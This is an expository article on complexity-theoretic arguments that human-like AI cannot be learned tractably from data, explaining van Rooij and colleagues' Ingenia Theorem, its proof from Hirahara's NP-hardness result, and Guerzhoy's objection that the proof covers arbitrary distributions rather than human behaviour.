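# Intractability arguments that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

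## What it means for learning to be computationally hard

An intractability argument about artificial intelligence is an argument that no feasible procedure could learn human-like cognition from examples, however much data and hardware its builders had. The best-known one comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They framed building such a system as the mathematical problem of finding a suitable program from samples of what people do in various situations. They offered a proof, the Ingenia Theorem, that no method solves this problem in a reasonable time, and concluded that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". The claim covers both human-like systems, which behave as people do, and human-level systems, which perform tasks as well as people do.

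Whether the theorem supports that conclusion is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without a little theoretical computer science, mostly about how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Polynomial and exponential time

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. Complexity theorists rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the size of the input, which can be counted in bits. The table compares an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

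| Input size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware barely helps with the right-hand column. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits in the same time, so someone making an intractability argument can let the other side assume as much hardware as it likes.

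Theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. This is an imperfect formal stand-in for the idea that a solution should take a reasonable amount of time and resources. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, but nobody could run it. The primer *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, 2026) describes a more lenient standard called fixed-parameter tractability, which allows the running time to grow very quickly with some quantity k, as long as k stays small and the rest of the growth is polynomial. If an algorithm takes 2ᵏ × n steps and k is 10, an input of a million bits takes about a billion steps, or roughly a second on a modern computer.

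### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP.

Three-colouring is a standard example of a problem in NP. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, the problem is to decide whether each point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A proposed colouring is easy to check by going through the lines. But 100 points allow 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, and no known polynomial-time method for finding a valid one works for every arrangement of lines.

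Three-colouring is also NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP: a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all the others. Most theorists believe that no such method exists. That belief is the conjecture P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it. Learning algorithms draw random examples, so results about learning usually need a slightly stronger conjecture, that polynomial-time algorithms which may flip coins cannot solve every problem in NP either, even if we let them err a third of the time. (Repeating such an algorithm and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes, so the allowance costs little.)

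A reduction shows that one problem is hard if another is. Suppose theorists already believe that problem A is hard. To show that B is hard too, they prove that a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. Proving the reverse, that a fast method for A would give a fast method for B, shows only that B is no harder than A, which is not evidence that B is hard.

### Learning, and its two costs

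The standard mathematical model of learning dates from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the four decades of work that followed. In this model, an unknown rule f assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every input. The learner knows only that f belongs to some class of rules. It receives examples, each an input x with its correct label f(x). The inputs are drawn at random from a distribution D, which sets how likely each input is. The learner must then output a hypothesis h, its own version of f.

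The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis mislabels a fresh input from D with probability at most ε. This is why the framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The definition must allow a failure probability δ because the learner may draw an unrepresentative batch of examples, and an error rate ε because no reasonable batch will contain every rare case.

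Learning requires both examples and computation, and the amounts required can differ greatly, as parity functions show. A parity function picks out some of the input bits and gives the label 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which bits were picked. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, the same number used to calculate the 40 trillion years in the table.

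Yet very few examples are enough to identify the correct function. If the inputs are random strings, any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of them, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. For 100-bit parity, the chance that even one wrong candidate still fits the data after 110 examples is below one in a thousand. For any input distribution, a learner that finds a candidate consistent with its data needs at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to reach accuracy 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidates. For 100-bit parity, with 99% accuracy and 99% confidence, that is about 7,400 examples.

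The bound depends on the logarithm of N, which matters for much more than parity. There are at most 2ᴷ programs K bits long, so the number of examples needed to choose among them grows only in proportion to K. Servedio points out that a learner with unlimited time can learn even the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers an enormous range of rules, from a polynomial number of examples. But trying every circuit takes exponentially long.

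Parity can be learned without the search. Each example gives an equation in unknowns s₁, s₂ and so on, where sᵢ is 1 if the rule uses bit i and 0 if it does not, and the arithmetic wraps around so that 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, for example, the input 110 with label 1 gives s₁ + s₂ = 1, the input 011 with label 1 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, and the input 111 with label 0 gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first equation to the last gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the rule is the parity of bits 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can solve the 100-bit case in roughly a million steps, which takes about a millisecond.

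This works only for a learner that can use individual examples. The computer scientist Michael Kearns studied learners that may ask only for averages over the data, and proved, without relying on any conjecture, that they cannot learn parity efficiently. So a problem may be easy for one kind of learner and intractable for another, even with the same data.

### When the labels are noisy

If random noise flips one label in ten, a few hundred examples are still enough to identify the true parity function, because it agrees with about 90% of the labels and each wrong one agrees with about half. But Gaussian elimination no longer works, because adding equations together also combines their errors. After a few dozen additions, the result is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

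Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for noisy parity, and Servedio reports a common belief that none exists. The best algorithm he cites takes time 2 raised to a power proportional to n/log n, which is slightly better than exponential. The belief is unproven. It rests on the long failure to find a polynomial-time method and on the problem's close relation to others, such as decoding random error-correcting codes, that researchers have tried for decades to solve efficiently without success.

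Noisy parity on 100 bits can still be learned in practice. One crude method is to pick 100 examples, assume that all 100 labels are right, solve the equations, and test the answer on further examples. If one label in ten is wrong, the assumption holds about once in 38,000 tries, so at a million steps a try the search takes minutes. At 1,000 bits it holds about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. An intractability claim describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, but doesn't by itself establish the size at which learning becomes impractical. It is fair to ask for that size with any such result, including one about human cognition.

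### Hard for whom, and on which examples

A reduction that appears in Servedio's survey shows how theorists prove that learning is hard, and also how much the proof leaves open. The rules to be learned have the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions on single bits, such as "bit 2 is on and bit 7 is off". The reduction turns any three-colouring puzzle into a set of labelled examples:

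- For each point i, create a string with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else, and label it positive.
- For each line between points i and j, create a string with 0s in positions i and j and 1s elsewhere, and label it negative.

If the puzzle has a solution, a rule of the right form fits all the examples. Let part A require a 1 in the position of every point that is not red, and let B and C do the same for green and blue. The string for a red point then satisfies A, and likewise for green with B and blue with C. The string for a line satisfies none of the parts, because its two points differ in colour, so each part requires a 1 in the position of at least one of them, where the string has a 0. Conversely, if a rule of this form fits all the examples, giving each point the colour of a part that its string satisfies produces a valid colouring.

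Suppose we run a fast learner on random draws from these examples and set the permitted error so low that its rule must label every example correctly. If the learner returns a rule that fits, the puzzle has a solution; otherwise it almost certainly has none. A fast learner would therefore solve three-colouring quickly, which most theorists think is impossible.

The proof applies only to learners that must answer in the same three-part form. If the answer can take another form, an algorithm can learn these rules in polynomial time. The reduction also uses examples made up to encode a puzzle, and a learner that fails on them may do well on examples from anywhere else.

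A problem can be hard in the worst case or on average. It is hard in the worst case if no fast method works on every instance, even though many instances may be easy, such as a three-colouring puzzle with no lines. It is hard on average if no fast method works even on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. P ≠ NP is a worst-case conjecture. Noisy parity, with random inputs and a random choice of bits, is conjectured to be hard on average. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a cipher must resist attack for typical keys. They build on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs.

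Valiant's original model requires the learner to succeed on every data distribution, so a proof that no fast algorithm can do this is a worst-case result over distributions. It shows that for every fast algorithm there is some distribution on which it fails, possibly a different one for each algorithm. It does not show that any particular distribution is hard, whether of photographs, English sentences or human behaviour.

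Learning can be much easier when the input distribution is fixed. Consider rules like those above but with many parts instead of three. If the inputs are uniformly random, a part that lists 30 conditions holds for about one string in a billion, so a learner can ignore it and lose almost no accuracy. Only short parts matter, and the fastest known algorithm runs in time not far above polynomial. Under an arbitrary distribution, the long parts may hold for every input drawn, and the fastest known algorithm is much slower.

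### What kind of limit is in question

Sceptics have offered many reasons why machines might fall short of people, and most have nothing to do with the difficulty of learning. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these reasons by the kind of limit involved. His subject is language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text one piece at a time.

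Some sceptics claim that human thought is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm could carry it out however long it ran. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever halt is uncomputable in this sense, and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that the mind does something no ordinary computer could do. Others hold that thinking is computable but takes too long. Guerzhoy places Jerry Fodor in this group because of his argument about the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. Some critics claim that language models cannot represent what they would need to, and liken them to older models that predicted each word from the few before it and so could not add arbitrary numbers. Others say that using language is not a computational process at all, so comparing it with what a model does is a category error.

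Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that cognition is computation, that the program behind it may run in polynomial time, and that a program within the engineer's size limit can imitate it well enough. They deny that anyone could find that program from data in a feasible time. Guerzhoy therefore classes their argument as one about learnability. He thinks a surprising number of sceptical arguments belong in that category once they are stated precisely. He describes the category as "unlearnable from feasible amounts of data", which fits their argument only loosely. The number of examples needed to pick out a program grows only in proportion to its length, so the obstacle in their problem is the search.

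There are roughly three views on whether that obstacle is real. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof concerns arbitrary distributions and so establishes nothing about the human one. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has shown it is not. Many people in machine learning go further and expect real data to be much easier to learn from than the worst case, because the data have structure and a learner can have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some rules over others) that suits it. The usual example, which Guerzhoy also cites, is the convolutional network, which seems to train easily on photographs because its design suits the structure of images.

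## The argument that human-like behaviour cannot be learned tractably

Van Rooij and colleagues build their proof around an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to make a human-like or human-level AI by machine learning. They remove every obstacle that real engineers face except the learning itself, then ask whether the job is feasible. If it is not, they reason, the real job must be at least as hard.

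### What Dr. Ingenia gets for free

Dr. Ingenia learns from a distribution D, which pairs situations with behaviours that people might display in them. The authors grant five favourable conditions, which they letter (a) to (e):

- (a) The engineer can sample from D randomly and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant material.
- (c) The engineer may use any method to produce the AI, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
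- (d) The engineer needs to succeed only occasionally, and success means matching human behaviour slightly more often than chance would.
- (e) The engineer has a guarantee that some algorithm meets this low bar.

Real engineers have much less to work with, because they usually train on material scraped from the internet without its context, and they rarely know who produced an item or what exactly prompted it. Condition (e) follows from computationalism, the thesis that cognition is a form of computation. If some computation in people's heads produces the behaviour in D, then that computation is an algorithm that behaves like D. Many other algorithms may also come close enough.

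The argument also allows every candidate algorithm to be fast. Van Rooij holds that human thinking must be tractable, and her September 2026 primer places cognitive functions within the tractable functions, which are a subset of the computable ones. So the theorem does not depend on thinking being too slow for a computer.

Each condition makes the job easier, so if it is intractable for Dr. Ingenia, it is also intractable for an engineer without these advantages. But the set-up also makes the job harder in one respect, because a method must work for every distribution D to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem. Guerzhoy objects that human behaviour is just one of these distributions.

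### The formal problem

The authors call the problem AI-by-Learning and state it as follows. Given an integer K and a way of sampling from D, find a description, at most K bits long, of an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n), taken over the randomness of the sampling, satisfies

> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n), for a situation s drawn from D.

A situation s is a string of n bits, long enough to encode whatever matters about the situation. A behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all 2ᵐ possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. The limit K is the memory Dr. Ingenia has for storing a program.

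A(s) is the behaviour that the algorithm produces in situation s, so the left-hand side is the probability that this behaviour is something a person might do. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the same probability for a behaviour picked at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat random picking. The method may draw unhelpful data and fail to find such an algorithm, so δ(n) is the probability that it succeeds.

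Suppose a behaviour is three bits long, so there are eight possible behaviours, and people might display two of them in any given situation. Picking at random is then human-like 25% of the time. With ε and δ both at 0.01, a learning method is good enough if one training run in a hundred finds an algorithm that is human-like 26% of the time. The algorithm also does not need to match how often people display each behaviour, so a behaviour that one person in a million would display counts as much as the usual one.

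The two margins can be any non-negligible functions, meaning that for some fixed d they stay above 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. For example, 1/n and 1/n¹⁰ are non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ is not.

The authors also require that the language for describing algorithms can express at least feedforward neural networks (in which signals pass through layers in one direction), logic circuits or finite-state machines (which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory). This excludes languages too simple to have any chance of capturing cognition. They think it would be justified to require that the language can express any computation, though the proof does not need this, because people can in principle produce endlessly many new sentences and carry out any computation with pen and paper.

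The proof does not depend on B_s containing human behaviours. B_s could equally contain the competent responses to s, and the result would then concern human-level performance rather than human-like behaviour. In both cases, Dr. Ingenia learns only from sampled pairs. An engineer who can also try out answers and see how they score, as the builders of game-playing programs do, has a different problem.

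### Perfect-vs-Chance

To prove that AI-by-Learning is hard, the authors need another problem that theorists already know to be hard. They use one called Perfect-vs-Chance, and concede that it is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human cognition. The solver gets a size limit k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It also gets a promise that one of two cases holds:

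- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits gives the right y for every x drawn.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is some fixed constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to decide which case it is in. With n = 100 and c = 0.1, the extra term in the chance case is about 10⁻¹⁹, so the best program of the permitted length does almost no better than a coin toss.

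A promise of this kind rules out intermediate cases, such as data on which the best short program is right 70% of the time. Any answer would count as correct on such data. The two extreme cases can still be hard to tell apart, because they differ in whether a suitable short program exists, and the solver is given only data. Trying all the programs of up to k bits would settle the question, but there are about 2ᵏ⁺¹ of them.

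In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard under randomised reductions, which may use random choices. This settled a question that the theorist Ko had raised about three decades earlier. Ko had also proved that a broad family of standard proof techniques could not settle it.

Hirahara's theorem is stronger than is necessary for the argument. In his chance case, even somewhat longer programs do no better than a coin toss, and neither do programs with unlimited running time. In his perfect case, the program computes a parity function. A 100-bit parity function takes about 100 bits to write out, one for each input bit, unless the pattern of chosen bits happens to have a shorter description. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data, and that the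 NP-hard part is deciding whether such a rule can be compressed into a small program. These instances are therefore hard because of the limit on program size.

### From a learner to an answer

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. One can then use M to build a fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance.

They treat the n-bit strings as situations and the single bits 0 and 1 as the possible behaviours, and they set Dr. Ingenia's limit K equal to k. Exactly one of the two behaviours is right for each string, so the chance level is 1/2. The strings have nothing to do with people, but M must work for any distribution. The procedure then has three steps:

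1. Run M on samples from the distribution to get a program. Do this many times, with new samples each time.
2. Test each program on further samples that M has not seen, and record how often it is right.
3. Take the program with the best score. If the score is clearly above one half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a flawless program of at most K bits exists, so condition (e) holds and each run of M has probability at least δ of producing a program that is right at least 1/2 + ε of the time. Under the promise, this program proves the perfect case even if it is far from flawless, because no program of the permitted length can noticeably beat a coin toss in the chance case. Even a very poor learner would therefore be enough to solve an NP-hard problem, which is why the theorem can require so little of Dr. Ingenia.

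In the chance case, no program M could return is accurate enough, so M's guarantee does not apply and M may behave in any way. The procedure can stop any run that exceeds M's time limit and reject any program longer than K bits. Any remaining program is right about half the time and will score about that in the tests, so the procedure answers "chance". It can err only if such a program does well in its test by luck, and larger tests make that as unlikely as desired.

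### How many runs and tests

The proof sketch uses a "large enough (yet polynomial)" number of runs and test samples. For example, if n = 100 and δ and ε are both 0.01, M may fail in 99 runs out of 100, and what it produces when it succeeds need be right only 51% of the time. The probability that 460 independent runs all fail is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%, so the chance of at least one success is just over 99%.

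The tests have to tell 51% from 50%, so the pass mark is 50.5%. A test on 100 samples is too small, because if 460 programs guess at random, the best will almost certainly get more than 60 right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a program's score on m independent samples is off by t or more in a given direction is at most e^(−2mt²). Here t is 0.005. To keep the probability of any error in the 460 tests to at most 1%, it is enough that each test goes wrong with probability at most 0.01/460, or about 1 in 46,000. This takes about 215,000 samples for each program and 99 million in all.

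With these numbers, the procedure is right about 99% of the time in both cases. Being right two-thirds of the time would have been enough to contradict the conjecture about randomised algorithms.

The whole procedure also runs in polynomial time if M and the programs it returns do, and if the margins δ and ε are non-negligible. If both margins are 1/n, the number of runs grows in proportion to n, and the number of samples per test grows slightly faster than n². If ε were 1/2ⁿ instead, each test would need more than 4ⁿ samples, and the procedure would no longer run in polynomial time. With non-negligible margins, the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so M cannot exist unless the conjecture is false.

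Van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning "provably infeasible", but they prove that it is NP-hard, and infeasibility follows only if one also accepts the conjecture.

The procedure uses only the programs that M returns, so the theorem covers any method that turns samples into a program, including neural networks and evolutionary search. This generality is the point of condition (c). Setting K equal to k works directly when programs are described in a general-purpose programming language. A language limited to circuits or neural networks needs a further argument about sizes because, as Hirahara points out, programs can express functions more compactly than circuits can.

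### What the authors infer about AI

Van Rooij and colleagues first challenge the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that building such a system amounts to searching a space of possible programs for one that behaves in the right way. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed is claiming to have a feasible procedure that provably finds the program if it exists, and the theorem rules out any such procedure.

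This is a good argument against anyone who claims that a method is guaranteed to learn human-like behaviour. But few forecasts depend on such a guarantee. People who expect current methods to reach human level because they have kept improving are making a prediction about one distribution, and that prediction could be right even if no method works on every distribution.

The paper draws a much stronger conclusion about actual systems. Engineers produce every real system either with a feasible procedure or by cutting short an infeasible one, and the paper concludes that in both cases the system fails to meet even the theorem's low standard. The system's errors "cannot be contained to be small", and it stays wrong "in exponentially many situations" however much its scores improve. The paper calls such a system a decoy, because it can seem human-like in casual use while rigorous tests show that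 it behaves differently from people. It also argues that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

This inference is weak because a worst-case result, which shows that no feasible procedure solves every instance, does not imply that a given feasible procedure fails on a given instance. To conclude that a particular system must be a decoy, one also has to show that human behaviour is among the hard instances, and nothing in the proof refers to human behaviour.

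Being wrong in exponentially many situations is also less damning than it sounds. There are 2¹⁰⁰ situations of 100 bits, so an algorithm that was human-like in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸. The substantive claim is that real systems do no better than chance, and evidence from language models bears directly on that claim.

The paper also extends the result to language, reasoning, problem-solving and perception. It argues that each of these is domain-general and must cope with an unlimited range of situations, so the theorem applies to each as it does to the whole mind. The theorem doesn't apply to a game such as chess, which has a fixed board and a small set of rules.

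The argument also applies to an engineer who hopes to model the mind piece by piece. If it were feasible both to make all the pieces and to put them together, it would be feasible to make the whole, which contradicts the theorem. So at least one of the two steps must be infeasible. According to the paper, if the pieces could be made at all, the infeasible step would be putting them together. This argument alone does not rule out building every piece, so the case against modelling a single capacity rests on the claim that each capacity is as open-ended as the mind itself.

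### How long is too long

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that small instances may be solvable, but they write that the resources needed become astronomical for situations of "real-world, human-level complexity". They base their claim about the next few decades on this.

NP-hardness rules out polynomial growth (given the conjecture) but does not imply that the time grows like 2ⁿ. Some NP-hard problems have algorithms that take closer to 2^√n steps. The rate makes little difference at the sizes that matter here. A page of English text has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits each. For n = 24,000, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need far longer than the remaining life of the sun to perform 2ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ or even 2^√n steps. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst case, the argument would be right about the timescale.

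The Ingenia Theorem does not rule out learning human-like behaviour tractably under fixed-parameter tractability, the more lenient standard in van Rooij's primer, provided that some quantity in the problem stays small. Trying every program up to the size limit K takes roughly 2ᴷ times a polynomial number of steps. This fits the definition, but K is enormous for any serious AI system. Some other feature of human behaviour might be small enough to help, but the theorem does not identify one or exclude the possibility.

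The paper includes the number of samples among the resources that become astronomical. This doesn't follow from the theorem as the claim about time does, because the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to K.

### Restatements for psychologists

Van Rooij and Guest brought the argument to a wider audience of psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published online in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* on June 16, 2026. They were responding to colleagues who want to use AI systems as stand-ins for human participants in experiments, or as theories of how the mind works.

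In the preprint, van Rooij and Guest draw two conclusions from the Ingenia Theorem. The first is that using machine learning to create human-level AI, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would consume astronomical resources: "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The second is that any system built in the short term is a decoy, so an experiment on it is not an experiment on a mind.

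They also limit the claim in a way that the 2024 paper makes less explicit. In a footnote, they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but not predict it in a domain-general way. They also changed the wording between versions, from the preprint's claim that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way to the published article's claim that they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable domain-general way.

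Van Rooij makes a stronger claim in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article. She says that AI systems can never be trained to human-level cognition and that companies "won't even be able to get close". The theorem cannot support "never" without a further premise about human behaviour. The softer wording in the journal also needs that premise, because it is still a prediction about what real systems can do with real data.

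The concession about narrow tasks may matter more than the theorem to psychologists who want to run experiments on AI systems. Most laboratory tasks are narrow, and if a system can mimic people on them, the theorem gives no reason to expect a mismatch in any particular experiment. Van Rooij and Guest reply with a different part of their case, that performance on a task is not a theory of the capacity behind it.

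### Computation without makeism

Computationalism is often taken as a reason to expect thinking machines. Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism but reject that expectation, and they coined the term "makeism" for the view that they think confuses the two. They define makeism as combining up to three ideas: (a) it is possible to build cognition computationally, (b) building it is sufficient for explaining it, and (c) building it is necessary for explaining it. All makeists accept (b), and some also accept (c).

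The paper finds makeism throughout the early history of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said there were already "machines that think, that learn and create", and expected them soon to handle the full range of problems that people can. In the late 1970s the AI researcher Wendy Lehnert argued that experimental psychology had no good way to study how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?", but that a programmer could write a model of the process, run it and see where it failed.

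"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" accepts much of this, including that experiments alone cannot explain cognition, that computational ideas help, and that a model's failures are informative. But it uses the Ingenia Theorem to reject the assumption that somebody could eventually write a program that does what people do. It suggests that the early enthusiasm faded because this assumption is false.

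Their objection to (b) rests on multiple realisability, the principle that different processes can compute the same thing, and does not depend on the theorem. Many different algorithms can sort a list, and a brain, a computer or a set of water pipes could each carry out any of them. A system that reproduced human behaviour exactly could therefore still work quite differently from a human mind.

Van Rooij and Guest point out that tide tables predicted the tides well long before anyone could explain them by the pull of the moon. A correlation between a model's internal activity and brain recordings also would not show that the model works like the brain. The parts of a digital clock can be correlated with those of an analogue one, even though the two clocks work differently.

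If the proof fails to cover human behaviour, the case against makeism would lose its support for the claim that nobody could build a human-like system. Its other claim, that building one wouldn't explain the mind, would be unaffected. A psychologist could accept that claim and still expect human-level AI soon.

Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to use computation to reason about theories instead of trying to build minds. A researcher states a capacity such as planning or categorisation as a precise problem, with specified inputs and outputs, and then asks whether any algorithm could solve it with realistic resources. If none could, the theory as stated cannot be right about people, who do plan and categorise. The researcher can then look for the smallest revision that makes the problem tractable while keeping the original idea, or abandon the theory. Simulations can still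 help researchers work out what a theory implies or whether a mechanism could produce some effect. Van Rooij and colleagues offer their own paper as an example of the approach, since it reaches a conclusion about cognition without building a model of it.

Van Rooij and Guest write that cognitive science is itself a cognitive activity, so computationalism implies that scientists' own theorising is also subject to computational constraints. They cite Rich and colleagues (2021) for the claim that generating theories of cognition is intractable too. On their view, no efficient and reliable procedure for it exists, and scientists can only propose theories, many of them "blatantly wrong", and carefully analyse what each can and cannot explain.

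## The objection that the proof covers all distributions, not the human one

Guerzhoy's main objection to the Ingenia Theorem is that its proof does not address human behaviour. He does not dispute Hirahara's result, and he agrees that the reduction works on one reading of the problem. But he argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. He first made the case in a 2024 preprint, and his taxonomy of sceptical arguments lists a 2026 version in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

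### One letter for two distributions

In the main text of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, D is the distribution of human behaviour that Dr. Ingenia samples from. In the proof, D generates the labelled bit strings in an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and these strings need not record anything a person did. The procedure in the proof relies on the learning method M beating chance on these strings too, whenever a perfect program exists.

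If M learns only human behaviour, it may return rubbish when given the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance. The procedure then cannot distinguish the perfect case from the chance case, and no contradiction follows. Such an M could exist even if P ≠ NP.

If M instead has to learn from any distribution that a fast program can sample from, the proof works. Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix does require this, since M must learn "regardless of the distribution". But he thinks the problem then no longer deserves the name AI-by-Learning, because it has become the general problem of learning a tractable function from examples. He considers it well known since Valiant's 1984 paper that some tractable functions are not learnable.

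### Every learner fails somewhere

Write H for the distribution of human behaviour. The proof and the conclusion about AI then make different claims:

- The proof shows, given the conjecture about randomised algorithms, that for every fast method M there is a distribution D on which M fails.
- The conclusion about AI requires that every fast method M fails on H.

In the proof's claim, the distribution D may change with the method M. The table shows an imaginary world with three methods and four distributions, where the proof's claim is true but the conclusion about AI is false.

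| | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | H (human behaviour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | fails | works | works | works |
| Method B | works | fails | works | fails |
| Method C | works | works | fails | fails |

Every method fails on some distribution, but method A learns human behaviour, and an engineer needs only one method that works. The table also has no distribution on which all three methods fail.

Complexity theorists have studied a less artificial world of this kind. The conjecture behind the Ingenia Theorem concerns the worst case, so it could be true even if typical instances of every NP problem were easy. Nobody has ruled this out. Suppose typical instances were easy and the algorithms that solved them reported every failure. Theorists have shown that for each fixed input distribution that a fast program can sample from, there would then be a fast method for learning any rule that a polynomial-size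 circuit computes.

The Ingenia Theorem would still hold in that world, but some fast method would learn human behaviour if a fast process generates the situations, a polynomial-size circuit can imitate the responses, and the engineer has room for a program somewhat larger than the smallest one that works. Deriving the hardness of H from the worst-case conjecture alone, under those conditions, would prove that this world is impossible, which is a famous open problem. An argument that H is hard therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as the average-case ones that cryptographers make.

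### Photographs and brightness

Guerzhoy also argues by reductio ad absurdum that the proof would establish too much. Every step still works if "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", because the proof uses no fact about D except that a fast program can sample from it. If the original shows that learning human behaviour is intractable, the new version shows that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable. But in 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a convolutional network that classified them well.

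He concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the formal problem fails to capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, the proof contains a flaw, or engineers have learned ImageNet even though it is intractable. He regards the last as a remote possibility, and a second example rules it out. The task is to say whether a photograph's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above or below 128. A method that averages the pixels and looks for a cut-off needs only about 530 examples to reach 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, whatever photographs it gets. The altered proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

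The proof does not distinguish narrow tasks from open-ended ones, so it would not support a reply from van Rooij and colleagues that sorting photographs, like chess, is too narrow a task for the theorem to cover. The proof's hard instances, which come from Hirahara, are as narrow as the brightness task, since they require a one-bit answer and the perfect program computes a parity function. The claim that open-endedness makes human behaviour hard to learn would need a separate argument.

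The reductio leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

### An easy corner of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one someone might make about satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem (NP-hard and itself in NP). A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x or not-y or z", and the solver has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets them all. If no condition mentions more than two variables, the puzzle is in a special case called 2-SAT, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

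A solver might have to satisfy the conditions "x or y", "not-x or y" and "not-y or z". If y is false, the first condition forces x to be true, and the second then forces y to be true, which is a contradiction. So y must be true, the third condition forces z to be true, and x can take either value. When each condition has two variables, ruling out one settles the other, so the solver can follow the consequences of each guess to the end. With three variables, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, so the solver may have to make many more guesses.

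Someone who called a 2-SAT puzzle intractable because SAT is NP-complete would be wrong. Whether human behaviour resembles 2-SAT or hard SAT puzzles depends on its structure, and Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues reached their conclusion without examining that structure.

### What the family would have to be

The comparison with SAT is generous in one way, because 2-SAT is an infinite family of puzzles and human behaviour looks more like a single puzzle. NP-hardness describes how the work grows over an infinite family. Any single instance has a trivial algorithm that prints the answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is. Chess on the ordinary board is finite, so theorists study its complexity by defining chess on an n × n board and letting n grow. To apply an NP-hardness result to human behaviour, someone has to define a similar infinite family that includes it.

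Van Rooij and colleagues index their distributions by n, the length of a situation in bits, but they do not specify which distributions count as human when n is large. One could keep the same people and lengthen the situations. Somebody who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through about seven billion words, or roughly 340 billion bits. Past that length, no one can take in the whole situation. The program that imitates these people need not grow, because their brains do not. If the limit K on the program's length stays fixed, the enormous factor of about 2ᴷ in the time needed to try every program is a constant, so this family of distributions is tractable in the theorem's formal sense.

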